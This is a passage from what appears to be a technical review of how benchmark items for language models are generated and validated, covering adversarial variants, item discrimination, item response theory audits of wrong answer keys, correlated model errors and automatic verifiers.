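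Li and colleagues tested 41 models from 2024 or earlier on seed questions and variants of them. GPT-4o fell from 90.0% on the seeds to 76.1% on the variants, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 90.2% to 73.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 89.2% to 69.6%. The best open model, Qwen2.5 72B, fell from 71.4% to 51.3%. People scored 96.0% on the seeds and 96.9% on the variants.

These averages combine types with very different results. The table shows two open models' accuracy on the English variants, measured in two ways. Likelihood scoring, a common method for HellaSwag, counts the ending the model rates most probable as its answer. With the other method, the model reads three solved examples, reasons step by step and names an option.

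| Variant type | Qwen2.5 72B, likelihood | Qwen2.5 72B, reasoning | Llama 3 70B, likelihood | Llama 3 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 86% | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| Put the sentences in order | 71% | 81% | 36% | 88% |
| Give the reason for the action | 67% | 91% | 57% | 92% |
| None of the above | 43% | 59% | 43% | 42% |
| Changed condition | 34% | 58% | 34% | 50% |
| Backward | 30% | 67% | 29% | 57% |
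| Negated | 5% | 80% | 4% | 77% |

With likelihood scoring, both models did better on the paraphrases than on the seeds, where they scored about 72%. A likely reason is that Qwen-Max reworded the opening and the right ending but left the wrong endings in their original, rougher prose. A model could then pick the right ending just by preferring smoother text. Likelihood scoring also suits some question types badly. For ordering questions, it compares the probabilities of strings such as "2-1-3" and "3-1-2". Llama's accuracy on these questions rose from 36% to 88% when it could reason instead.

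The "none of the above" type is supposed to test whether a model recognises missing information, and the generator is supposed to remove key details to create it. The published barbell example instead adds a fact, the forgotten gloves, that rules out all four endings, so it tests a changed condition. A model can fail such an item even if it is good at recognising missing information.

### What the 9% on negated items measures

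Li and colleagues report an average accuracy of 9.01% across all models on negated items. In the later *SAGE* paper, Li and colleagues write that GPT-4o drops from about 90% on HellaSwag to 9% under negation. Neither paper's tables give GPT-4o's accuracy on negated items, so the 9% may be the average for all models, misattributed to GPT-4o.

The detailed results suggest that the 9.01% average on negated items is dominated by open models under likelihood scoring. Those models mostly scored between 4% and 10%, with an average of about 6%. The four closed models must have averaged about a third if the 9.01% covers all 41 models, or about a quarter if it leaves out the 12 instruction-tuned versions of open models. GPT-4o's own accuracy on negated items is unknown. Its 70.2% average over the seven English types is compatible with 9% on negated items and about 80% on the other six.

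An accuracy of 5% on items with four options is far below the 25% that guessing would give. A model that simply ignored the endings would do better. Likelihood scoring probably explains much of this. For an ending with words w₁ to wₙ and length L, the score is

score = (1/L) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | opening, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

People usually deny things that somebody might have expected. Few would write that a lady at a barbell "will not" swing and land in her own arms, because nobody thought she would. They would more naturally write that she will not lift the weight. The rule for negated items counts the least plausible ending as correct, but likelihood scoring selects the most natural one, so a model that predicted English text perfectly could score close to zero.

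This would also explain why larger models did no better. On negated English items, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 7% by likelihood and Qwen2.5-72B scored 5%. When they saw three examples and could reason, they scored 42% and 80%.

Likelihood scoring does not fully explain these scores. When the models reasoned without examples, Qwen2.5 72B got 44% of the English negated items right and Llama 3 70B still got only 4%. Llama chose the right reason for an action in 78% of cases, so it could handle the answer format. When examples were given, they may have taught the models which reading of "will not" the test counted as correct, or helped them with negation itself.

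The barbell item, "The lady will not …", can be read in two ways that are easy to confuse. As an unfinished story, it has no unique ending, because she might change her mind about lifting the weight. It has a unique answer if it is read as a question about which of four things she is least likely to do, but the item doesn't include an instruction to read it that way. The negated business item is clearer because it contains an explicit question.

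### Why people can answer the negated items

The high human scores are good evidence against the charge that the items are unfair. Three crowdworkers who had not helped build the test answered 25 English and 25 Chinese seeds and their 350 variants. They averaged 96.0% on the English variants, or about seven mistakes in 175. Even if all seven mistakes were on the 25 negated items, the workers would have got about 72% of those right.

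The researchers measured this score after annotators had removed the candidates whose keys looked wrong to them, so it is weak evidence of how fairly Qwen-Max writes questions. It suggests that most of the surviving negated items have a key that people can find.

The comparison between the workers and the open models is not fair. The workers saw all four options together and could notice that three were sensible and one was absurd, whereas likelihood scoring had the model rate each ending separately, without seeing the others. The closed models answered in text, so the gap between closed and open models may partly reflect the scoring method as well as ability. A better comparison would give every model the same four options and an explicit question, then report accuracy on the seeds under the same conditions.

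### Negation in newer models

Later studies suggest that models do have trouble with negation, though some of their tests have the same problems. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared the probabilities that models assign to two possible next words. Most models were almost perfect on positive prompts, and all were significantly worse on negated ones. Yet negation changed the models' internal processing even when this did not show in their output. Accuracy on negated prompts rose when the researchers disabled parts of the models that seemed to carry a shortcut, although the published gains are for whichever layer worked best. A model can therefore score low on this kind of test even if the word "not" affected its processing.

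Models still make mistakes when they give open-ended answers, which avoid the problem of likelihood scoring. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used material from six benchmarks of factual knowledge, logical reasoning and questions about pictures. Models changed their answer in only 28.9–62.6% of cases when the prompt was negated. When they did change it, 87–98% of the new answers were of the right kind. For instance, when asked for a city that is *not* the capital of France, a model that did not repeat "Paris" would usually name another city.

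This design makes validity easier to prove because the checker only has to confirm that the original answer is no longer right, even if the negated question has thousands of right answers. However, repeating an answer is an error only if it was right the first time. A model that wrongly names Lyon as the capital of France can correctly name it again when asked for a city that is not the capital. Counting every repeated answer as an error therefore overstates the errors of weak models, unless the count is limited to questions whose original version the model answered correctly.

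Some negated questions are ambiguous even to fluent speakers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements about what is likely or possible. Average accuracy was 68–71% for the five positive phrasings and 29–58% for the negated ones. The phrasing "does it not follow" lowered accuracy the most. On it, 21 models scored at least 10 points lower than on the other negated phrasings, and Google's Gemma 4 31B and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each dropped by 60 points or more.

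A drop of 60 points leaves a model with at most 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. The strong models were evidently answering the opposite question fairly consistently. In ordinary English, "Does it not follow that she is guilty?" usually means "Surely it follows?", and a speaker who agrees says yes. An answer key based on the literal meaning would mark that answer wrong. The strongest models may have fallen furthest because they applied the usual reading most consistently.

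*SAGE* also tested newer open models. Gemma 3 27B, from 2025, scored 66.2% on HellaSwag seeds and 34.4% on the seven types of variant. Qwen3.5 35B, from 2026, scored 71.8% and 37.6%. Negated items accounted for the largest share of the drop in every model family. Within each family, larger models lost more because they did better on the seeds but hardly better on the variants.

These scores are very close to those of older open models under likelihood scoring, which was probably used here too. On MMLU, Qwen3.5 35B scored only 58% on the original questions, compared with 75% for the smaller and older Gemma 3 12B, which also suggests that the test set-up lowered some models' scores. The results are therefore weak evidence about how Qwen3.5 handles adversarial questions when it can read the options and reason.

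### Eight changes to school mathematics problems

Word problems with numerical answers avoid most of the trouble with answer options. *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains eight variants of each of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, 10,552 in all. Three of the eight change the numbers, by using new values, adding digits, or replacing whole numbers with decimals and fractions. The other five add a calculation, reverse the problem, reword it, insert a distracting statement or remove a necessary fact.

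GPT-4 wrote the variants and proposed the answers. Human annotators reviewed them all and revised 18.9%. GPT-4's errors included distracting statements that changed the answer, changes nobody had asked for, and wrong answer keys. At least three annotators checked a tenth of the variants and agreed in 90% of cases.

| Test-taker | GSM8K | GSM-Plus | Loss in points | Loss relative to GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
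| People | 96.8% | 98.8% | −2.0 | −2% |
| GPT-4 | 93.3% | 85.6% | 7.7 | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.6% | 61.2% | 12.4 | 17% |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.7% | 40.0% | 16.7 | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.4% | 8.1% | 5.3 | 39% |

GSM-Plus uses relative loss as its main measure of robustness. On this measure, Llama 2 7B looks more than twice as fragile as GPT-3.5, although Llama lost less than half as many points. Relative and absolute loss are both valid measures, but a ranking of models by robustness depends on which one the reader uses.

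The paper also reports how often models solved both the seed and the variant, which GPT-4 did in 81.5% of pairs. It follows that GPT-4 solved only the seed in 11.7% of pairs and only the variant in 4.0%. As with paraphrases, the net loss includes both gains and losses.

Models did fairly well when only the numbers or wording changed. They did much worse when a problem lacked a fact, needed a different or additional calculation, or contained a distracting statement. Some of the drop occurred because the variants were harder. In one, Janet also uses two eggs a day for a hair mask, which adds a step to the solution. People's near-perfect scores show that the variants are solvable, but not that they are as easy as the seeds, because a person can take twice as long, make more notes and still get full marks.

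Scores on questions with a missing fact also depend on the instructions. If the prompt asks for a number, a model may fill in a plausible value for the missing fact because it is following the instruction. A test can separate this from a failure to detect that the fact is missing by stating that some problems have no answer. It should also include complete problems, or a model could score well by calling every problem unanswerable.

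Correcting the variants lowered GPT-4's score slightly, from 87.4% on the versions it wrote to 85.6% on the corrected ones. The researchers take the small difference as a sign that GPT-4 gained little from having written the variants. However, GPT-4 could match its own mistakes in the uncorrected answer keys, so the corrections that lowered its score may have raised other models' scores.

### Harder questions hurt more than noise

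Wang, Long and colleagues (2024) compared similar changes across four tests in *Benchmark Self-Evolving*: GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) and CLUTRR (puzzles about family relationships). They took 100 items from each test and kept those that GPT-4 answered correctly. GPT-4 then wrote the variants and checked them. A variant passed only if GPT-4 accepted the proposed answer and rejected a deliberately wrong one. This check removed about 24% of the variants.

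Asking a more complicated question lowered scores the most, followed by changing key details of the text ("polarity reversing") and asking a different question. Paraphrasing and adding noise had little effect. On GSM8K, the score of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, fell from 93.3% to 60.8% when the question was new or more complicated, and from 91.3% to 79.3% on the paraphrased, noisy and reversed versions combined. GPT-4's score fell from 100% to 85.0% on the first group and from 100% to 97.1% on the second.

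The label "polarity reversing" can be misleading, because the published example changes the numbers in Janet's problem without negating anything. The complicated version asks how many days she needs to save $100, so the solver must find her daily income, divide $100 by it and round up. A lower score on that question shows that longer problems are harder and is not evidence of fragile understanding. Harder questions like this are still useful when a test has become too easy.

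GPT-4 scored perfectly on the seeds because Wang and colleagues kept only those it had answered correctly. Regression to the mean would therefore lower its score somewhat on a second run, even with identical wording. GPT-4 also approved the new answer keys, which tends to reduce the loss. Its 2.9-point loss is too small to interpret without a control for both effects.

To check the variants, Wang and colleagues read 115 that ChatGPT had answered wrongly, five for each combination of change and test. They judged 110 of these questions (95.7%) to be correct, with a 95% interval of about 90% to 98%. If at most a tenth of ChatGPT's failures on the new and complicated GSM8K questions came from faulty items, those faults would explain at most about 4 of the 32.5 points it lost, and the rest would be real mistakes.

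Distracting information was among the most harmful changes in GSM-Plus but among the least harmful for Wang and colleagues. Their examples suggest that this is because the distractions in GSM-Plus are harder to ignore. In Wang and colleagues' version of Janet's problem, she also has milk from her cows, but she keeps it and sells only the eggs. In the GSM-Plus version, she feeds two eggs to her parrot and a neighbour replaces them with two of his own. The answer is still $18, but only because the subtraction and addition cancel out, so the added statement is part of the calculation.

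Newer models seem to handle truly irrelevant statements well, since their scores drop only slightly on the audited NoOp-style items. The GSM-Plus and Benchmark Self-Evolving scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are mainly useful for comparing the effects of different kinds of changes to questions.

### Hard for models, easy for people

AdvScore, a measure proposed in 2024, compares the answers of people and models to judge whether an item is adversarial. The item must be harder for models than for people, and it must separate more able answerers from less able ones. A low score from models is therefore not enough. Prompting a model to write adversarial items, as BenchBench does, does not guarantee that they meet either requirement.

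Each of the three items in this invented example is answered incorrectly by most models. "Able" people are those who score high on the rest of the test, and "less able" people are those who score low on it.

| Item | Models correct | Able people correct | Less able people correct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 95% | 75% | A real weakness of the models |
| B | 30% | 40% | 20% | Hard for everyone |
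| C | 30% | 55% | 85% | A wrong key or a second right answer |

Item A meets both conditions: it separates people by ability and is easier for people than for models. Item B also separates people by ability but is barely easier for them than for the models. On Item C, more able people do worse than less able people, perhaps because they notice a detail that makes the answer key wrong. Comparing only the averages would make Item C look adversarial, since 70% of people and 30% of models get it right.

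The negated HellaSwag-Pro items meet the first condition by a wide margin. Under likelihood scoring, they do not separate the models, since the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models both scored between 5% and 7%. With examples and reasoning, the same items separate them well, so whether an item makes a good adversarial question can depend on how researchers collect the answers.

The comparison also depends on which people take part. Experts might easily answer a chemistry question that both crowdworkers and models get wrong. An item can also stop being adversarial as models improve, even though its text and answer key stay the same, so measuring its effect on 2024 models does not show its effect on 2026 models.

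### Rewordings aimed at one model

Researchers have found that small rewordings of MMLU questions can lower the scores of selected models more than those of others, and can change the models' ranking. This works because different models fail on different wordings.

Choosing rewordings that one model fails can make two equally robust models score very differently. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and each has a 5% chance of failing any rewording of those questions. Someone who wants A to look worse writes ten rewordings of every question and looks for one that A fails and B answers correctly. If failures are independent, the chance of finding one for each of those 800 questions is 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.95)¹⁰, or about 39%. Using those rewordings and leaving the other questions unchanged would cut A's score from 80% to about 49%, while B's would stay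 at 80%. Failures on similar wordings are not independent, so the actual effect would be smaller.

Human review of the wording would not prevent this, because every rewording could be fair and the bias comes from which ones are chosen. The bias can also arise by accident when developers keep the variants that are hard for one model, as Choi did with Llama 3.1 8B.

Leaderboard developers can keep the selection of wordings from biasing the ranking by fixing the wordings before any ranked model has answered them, or by drawing them at random from a large pool. If they need models to select difficult items, they can leave those models and their close relatives out of the ranking. They can also publish the rejected wordings so that others can test whether the order of the models depends on the selection.

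## What the answers of many models reveal about item quality

Once many models have taken a test, researchers can look for faulty items in the pattern of right and wrong answers without reading the questions. This takes little enough work to do for thousands of items. But the pattern can only show that an item's results are odd, so someone still has to read the item to find out why.

### Difficulty and discrimination in a small test

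In this invented example, six models answer five items. A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score on items 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Difficulty** | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 50% | |
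| **Discrimination** | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.46 | −0.89 | |

The difficulty row gives the share of models that got each item wrong. The discrimination row gives the correlation between the results on the item and the models' scores on the other items:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average score on the other items among models that got this item right, and M₀ is the same average among models that got it wrong. The standard deviation of those scores across all models is s, and p is the share of models that got the item right. For item 5, M₁ is 1, M₀ is 3.67, s is 1.49 and p is 0.5, which gives −0.89.

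Items 3 and 5 are equally difficult, but only the weaker models get item 5 right. A wrong answer key would explain this. If A, B and C all chose the same option and that option is correct, fixing the key changes the item's discrimination from −0.89 to +0.89. Item 5 also lowers the measured discrimination of the other items. Without it, the discrimination of item 3 would be 0.78 instead of 0.45.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* gives a formal reason to expect positive values. If a model's total score captures everything the test measures about it, the chance of success on every item rises with the same underlying ability, so models that do well on one item should tend to do well on any other.

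With only a few models, a sound item can show negative discrimination by chance. By a rough calculation, an item with a true discrimination of 0.25 would have a negative estimated value about a quarter of the time with ten models and about 1% of the time with 80.

### Six generators and a panel of ten

For BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues had six models write test items from summaries of a subject and gave the items to a panel of ten other models. The items were for nine tests covering four subjects, some of them in both English and Chinese or with pictures. For the English computer science test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also wrote items and joined the panel, bringing it to twelve models.

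Automatic checks left 14,893 of the 16,669 items. A program removed items with format errors, and a model judge checked for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, using some of the panel's answers as evidence. Zheng and colleagues calculated discrimination only for items whose answers a program could mark.

| Generator | Items removed | Average discrimination | Items with negative discrimination | Average share of panel correct |
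|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84.0% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 80.8% |

Generators that had more items removed tended to write items that discriminated less (correlation −0.62). Zheng and colleagues suggest that many tests look hard because they contain invalid or ambiguous items. But the correlation is based on only six generators, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.95 to +0.38. Without GPT-5 mini, the correlation shrinks to −0.15. The removal rate was also almost uncorrelated (0.06) with the panel's accuracy on the remaining items, so these averages do not show that generators with many faulty items wrote harder tests.

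Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between a model's ability to answer questions and its ability to write them. They measured writing ability with a combined score that rewards discrimination and penalises removed items and negative values. They do not state the number of models, but the value fits the six that both wrote and answered questions. If the two abilities were unrelated, six models would produce a correlation at least this high about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore equally weak evidence that good answerers write better tests and that writing is a separate skill.

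The ranking of the generators also changed from test to test. Qwen3-Next had the lowest average discrimination overall but the highest, 0.434, on the Chinese computer science test. The checks removed 23.9% of Llama 4 Maverick's items from that test but only 6.4% from the English version.

### Rankings, families and adversarial items

Zheng and colleagues compared the model rankings from each generator's test with a reference ranking. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, varied sharply. On some tests all the generators produced similar rankings, but on others the ranking depended on which generator had written the items. Sampling error could explain some of this variation. In the tests with published counts, each generator had between 221 and 294 items left, so a score of 85% has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points. The reference ranking sometimes came from the combined results of the generated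 tests, and high agreement then shows only that the generators agree with one another.

Models' scores mostly differed little between items written by their own family and items written by others. On the English computer science test, five of the eight families scored 0.7 to 2.6 points higher on their own family's items, and Grok showed almost no difference. Qwen scored 3.1 points lower on its own family's items, and Claude scored 9.1 points lower. Both families had written harder items than most. The whole panel scored about 4 points lower on Qwen's items than on the others, which would account for Qwen's gap, and about 3 points lower on Claude's, which would account for about a third of Claude's gap.

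The effect of asking for adversarial items varied widely between generators and subjects. In the most extreme case Zheng and colleagues mention, a Chinese test about other people's beliefs, the strongest models scored 62.1 points lower on Qwen3-Next's adversarial items than on its standard ones. They call this effective adversarial design, but no people took the items, so nobody knows whether the items were easy for humans, as AdvScore requires, or confusing.

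Two people audited a sample of 150 items, 25 from each of the six main generators, and both rated 146 of them. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of those 146 items (3.4%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5% to 8%). The raters gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the items, but mostly because both found nearly everything acceptable. The published figures imply that they agreed on only one of the five items flagged as flawed.

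Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.32 for fatal flaws and 0.02 for whether the key was correct. For ambiguity it was −0.88, so the two raters systematically disagreed. Zheng and colleagues also drew the sample from several quality groups instead of at random. The audit is therefore reasonable evidence that unusable items were uncommon, but it provides little evidence about how many keys were wrong.

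### Why a hard item may be an ambiguous one

Suppose a question has two defensible answers but the answer key lists only one. If strong models split evenly between them, half will be marked wrong, and the question will look as difficult as a sound one that only half of them can solve.

The BenchBench counts fit this explanation. The checks removed 4.3% of the items that generators had labelled easiest and 19.9% of those labelled hardest. They also removed 8.1% of standard items and 18.5% of adversarial ones. The judge may have misclassified some difficult items as faulty, which would explain part of these differences.

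Experts who did not know which items were hard found a similar pattern. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) collected 380 multiple-choice bioengineering questions from 22 research groups and gave them to 21 models. It then mixed the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly with 20 that every model answered correctly. Specialists from 17 groups reviewed the mixed list and voted to keep, revise or remove each question.

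| Questions | Keep | Revise | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hardest (0 to 3 models correct) | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 easiest (all 21 models correct) | 15 | 5 | 0 |

The reviewers blamed many of the failures on ambiguous wording, more than one defensible answer, or vague superlatives such as "most effectively enhances". People had written these questions, and experts had already reviewed them once, so hard items can contain unnoticed ambiguity no matter who writes them. The 80% fault rate applies only to the hardest questions on the test and would probably be lower among moderately hard ones.

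Difficulty is a poorer guide to faulty items than discrimination. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) tested how well different statistics find faulty items that earlier audits had identified. The table gives the chance that each statistic ranks a random faulty item as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing would give 0.50.

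| Statistic | High school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Discrimination (correlation with the rest of the test) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| New measure | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

For each item, the new measure calculates how much of the item's variation each other item can explain, assuming that success on the two should rise together. It did clearly better than ordinary discrimination on high school mathematics and about the same on the other two tests. Hardy and colleagues point out that a suspicious value does not identify the fault. In one GSM8K item from *Fantastic Bugs*, the question and answer key were sound, but the automatic marker accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00".

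### A curve for every item

Item response theory, a set of methods developed for human examinations, describes each item by a curve that gives the chance of success at every level of ability. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a version with four parameters per item. The chance that model m matches the key on item i is

P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) × σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

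| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θₘ | The model's ability, on a scale where the panel has an average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 |
| bᵢ | The item's difficulty, which is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two limits |
| aᵢ | The item's discrimination, or how steep the curve is |
| cᵢ | The chance that a very weak model matches the key, for example by guessing |
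| dᵢ | The chance that an extremely strong model matches the key |

For a four-option item with a = 2, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1, a model two standard deviations below average has a 26% chance of matching the key, an average model 63%, and a model two standard deviations above average 99%. If d is 0 instead, their chances are 25%, 13% and less than 1%. Better models then give the keyed answer less often, as one would expect if the key were wrong.

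To find such items, Land and Bikel fit each curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. With d at 1, the curve can only rise or stay level as ability increases. With d at 0, it can only fall or stay level. The signal is the difference in fit:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, which measures how well the curve predicts the actual answers. Land and Bikel flag an item when Δℓ is above zero, which means that the falling curve fits better.

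Suppose the five weakest of ten models match the key and the five strongest do not. The rising curve fits best when it is flat at 50%, which gives a log-likelihood of ln 0.5, or −0.69. A steep falling curve predicts every answer almost perfectly, so its log-likelihood is near 0 and Δℓ is about 0.69. Real patterns are less clear-cut, and the wrong keys that Land and Bikel publish as examples have Δℓ values between about 0.05 and 0.4.

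Estimating d directly would be simpler, but it does not rank items well, since the estimate was above 0.999 for 12,357 of the 19,164 items. It also missed some wrong answer keys because the fitting procedure settled on a poor solution.

Faulty items could distort the ability estimates that all the curves depend on. Land and Bikel therefore estimated ability from 16,300 items on which stronger models tended to do better, then held those estimates fixed while fitting each item.

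### What Land and Bikel found

The audit covered 114 models from 2023 to 2026 and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks contain factual or mathematical multiple-choice questions. In the other four, each item is a prompt with two or more responses, and the answer key marks the response that is supposed to be better. Developers use these preference tests to evaluate models that judge other models' output.

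The method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong answer key or were subjective (no single answer was clearly best), compared with 3% of unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% had a wrong key. One flagged question, based on a GSM8K problem, asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options, and the key is 150.

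Most of these verdicts came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which read each item along with up to three explanations from strong models that agreed with the key and up to three from models that preferred the leading alternative. Land and Bikel themselves read every item with Δℓ above 0.05, except those in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many faults but sometimes accepted a key when "subjective" would have been a more accurate verdict.

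GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it from the panel left the ranking of items almost unchanged, so its own answers did not drive the result. Its judgments could still reflect biases it shares with the other strong models, whose disagreement with the key raises Δℓ.

These percentages suggest, as a rough estimate, that the method missed more than two-fifths of the faulty or subjective items. It flagged about 700 of them and missed about 550, which is 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items. A much simpler method, which ranks items by how often the ten strongest models miss them, did almost as well, with 91.5% precision in the top 200. Counting the failures of all models gave only 73.5%, so the failures of strong models are the more useful sign.

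The 81% figure applies mainly to preference tests, which supplied 842 of the 874 flagged items. The method flagged only about 0.4% of items in the multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. More than two-thirds of all flagged items came from RM-Bench, where many answer keys were set by how the items were built. For its chat items, GPT-4o wrote a good response, and a copy with deliberate errors served as the wrong answer. In the hardest version, the good response is very short and the faulty one is long and well formatted.

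The method flagged 32% of those hard chat items. In one item, the task is to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The keyed response only restates the task in one sentence, while the "wrong" response contains a working program. Generating items by rule can therefore produce a wrong key even when every step follows the rule, if shortening the good response makes it useless.

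Wrong keys can also help detect contamination, because a capable model is otherwise unlikely to agree with them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged keys in the preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest it may have been trained on the benchmark data or tuned too closely to these tests, but they cannot tell which.

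### Mistakes that models share

All these methods assume that better models are more likely to be right, so they can fail when strong models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to MMLU's four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since good models that all chose the true answer would be counted as sharing an error.

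Later results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers on GPQA. That comparison covered only 46 questions, and the shared errors could come from common misconceptions or from faulty items.

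A sound item can look faulty when models make the same mistake. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond items, although two experts had independently answered each GPQA question correctly before it entered the test. On such items, weak models seem to guess while stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong answer, and the responses look the same as they would if the answer key were wrong.

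The opposite error matters more for generated tests. If a generator writes a wrong key because of a misconception that other strong models share, those models will match the key and weaker ones often won't. The item will then have high discrimination and a rising curve. No statistic based only on these models' answers can separate it from a good item, so the key has to be checked by a person or against a reliable source.

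### Small panels and unanimous answers

Land and Bikel repeated their analysis with fewer models, spread over the same range of ability. The table shows how many of the 100 most suspicious items had wrong keys, excluding subjective ones.

| Models in panel | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|
| 114 | 98% |
| 57 | 97% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 15 | 85% |
| 7 | 71% |

A panel of similar models would probably be worse at finding faulty items, because their answers add less new information. *Fantastic Bugs* recommends 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. In its tests on nine benchmarks, with panels of 40 to 91 models, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the 50 most suspicious items per benchmark. The main BenchBench panel had only ten models from six organisations, so its discrimination values are too noisy to identify individual items as faulty, although averages over hundreds of items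 are more stable.

Small panels of models also limit what researchers can learn about a whole test. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) examined whether the eight subject areas in Humanity's Last Exam measure separate abilities. With 428 items and only 29 models, the standard method, confirmatory factor analysis, would have given invalid results, so the researchers used less direct methods.

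Discrimination cannot be calculated for an item that every model passes or every model fails, because the results do not vary. Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 items, 8% of the total, because all the models other than those trained only to score responses gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the key on 27 of these items. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged that 22 had wrong keys and five were subjective. The main method therefore missed some of the clearest faults in the data, which would have appeared in a simple list of items that every model fails.

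Questions that every model answers correctly can also be flawed. The bioengineering reviewers wanted to revise five of the 20 questions in this group. The answer key may be wrong in a way that matches an error all the models make, or the wording may be loose but still leave the intended answer obvious.

### Topics that the test leaves out

Discrimination measures how well an item fits with the rest of the test, so it depends on what else the test contains. In a test with 95 algebra questions and five on probability, the probability questions could look faulty because they measure something different. Removing them would raise the average discrimination, but the test would no longer cover probability. Hardy and colleagues recommend analysing topics separately in such cases.

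Models' answers cannot show that a test omits a topic. BenchBench's generators worked from subject summaries based on existing benchmarks, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries have the same gaps as their sources. Finding those gaps requires comparing the questions with an independent description of the subject, such as a syllabus.

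## How well automatic filters remove bad questions

Few developers can afford to have experts read thousands of generated questions, or to collect answers from 60 models and look for odd patterns, so they usually let a verifier decide which questions to keep. The verifier can be a program that computes the answer, a set of models that answer the question, or a model that judges the question against written criteria. Verifiers can keep faulty questions and discard good ones. Studies usually inspect only the questions that passed, so they can miss the second kind of error.

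### Computing the answer with a program

*BenchEvolver* (2026) turns programming problems that have become too easy into harder ones. A model first changes the solution program so that the old method no longer works, then writes a problem and tests to match. The system checks the new solution against a slow but simple program and a model's prediction of the example outputs, both produced from the problem text alone. If they disagree, the system attempts up to three repairs before discarding the problem. The simple program is often too slow for the largest tests, so their expected outputs come from the new solution alone.

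Claude Opus 4.7 judged 97.7% of the accepted problems valid with GPT-5.4 mini as the generator, compared with 79.3% when GPT-5.4 mini wrote the problem text first. Six expert programmers rated the new problems slightly clearer than the originals (4.83 against 4.45 out of 5), but their published ratings do not cover correctness. For a final benchmark, the researchers started with 90 new problems and kept the 64 that human reviewers rated highly enough and that models solved neither too often nor too rarely. The researchers do not report how many problems failed on quality alone.

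A question can be invalid even if its answer was calculated correctly, because the wording may be ambiguous or describe a different calculation. *DRBENCHER* (2026) generates questions that require looking up facts and calculating with them, and a program computes every answer key. People still judged only 76% of the questions valid.

### Having other models answer each step

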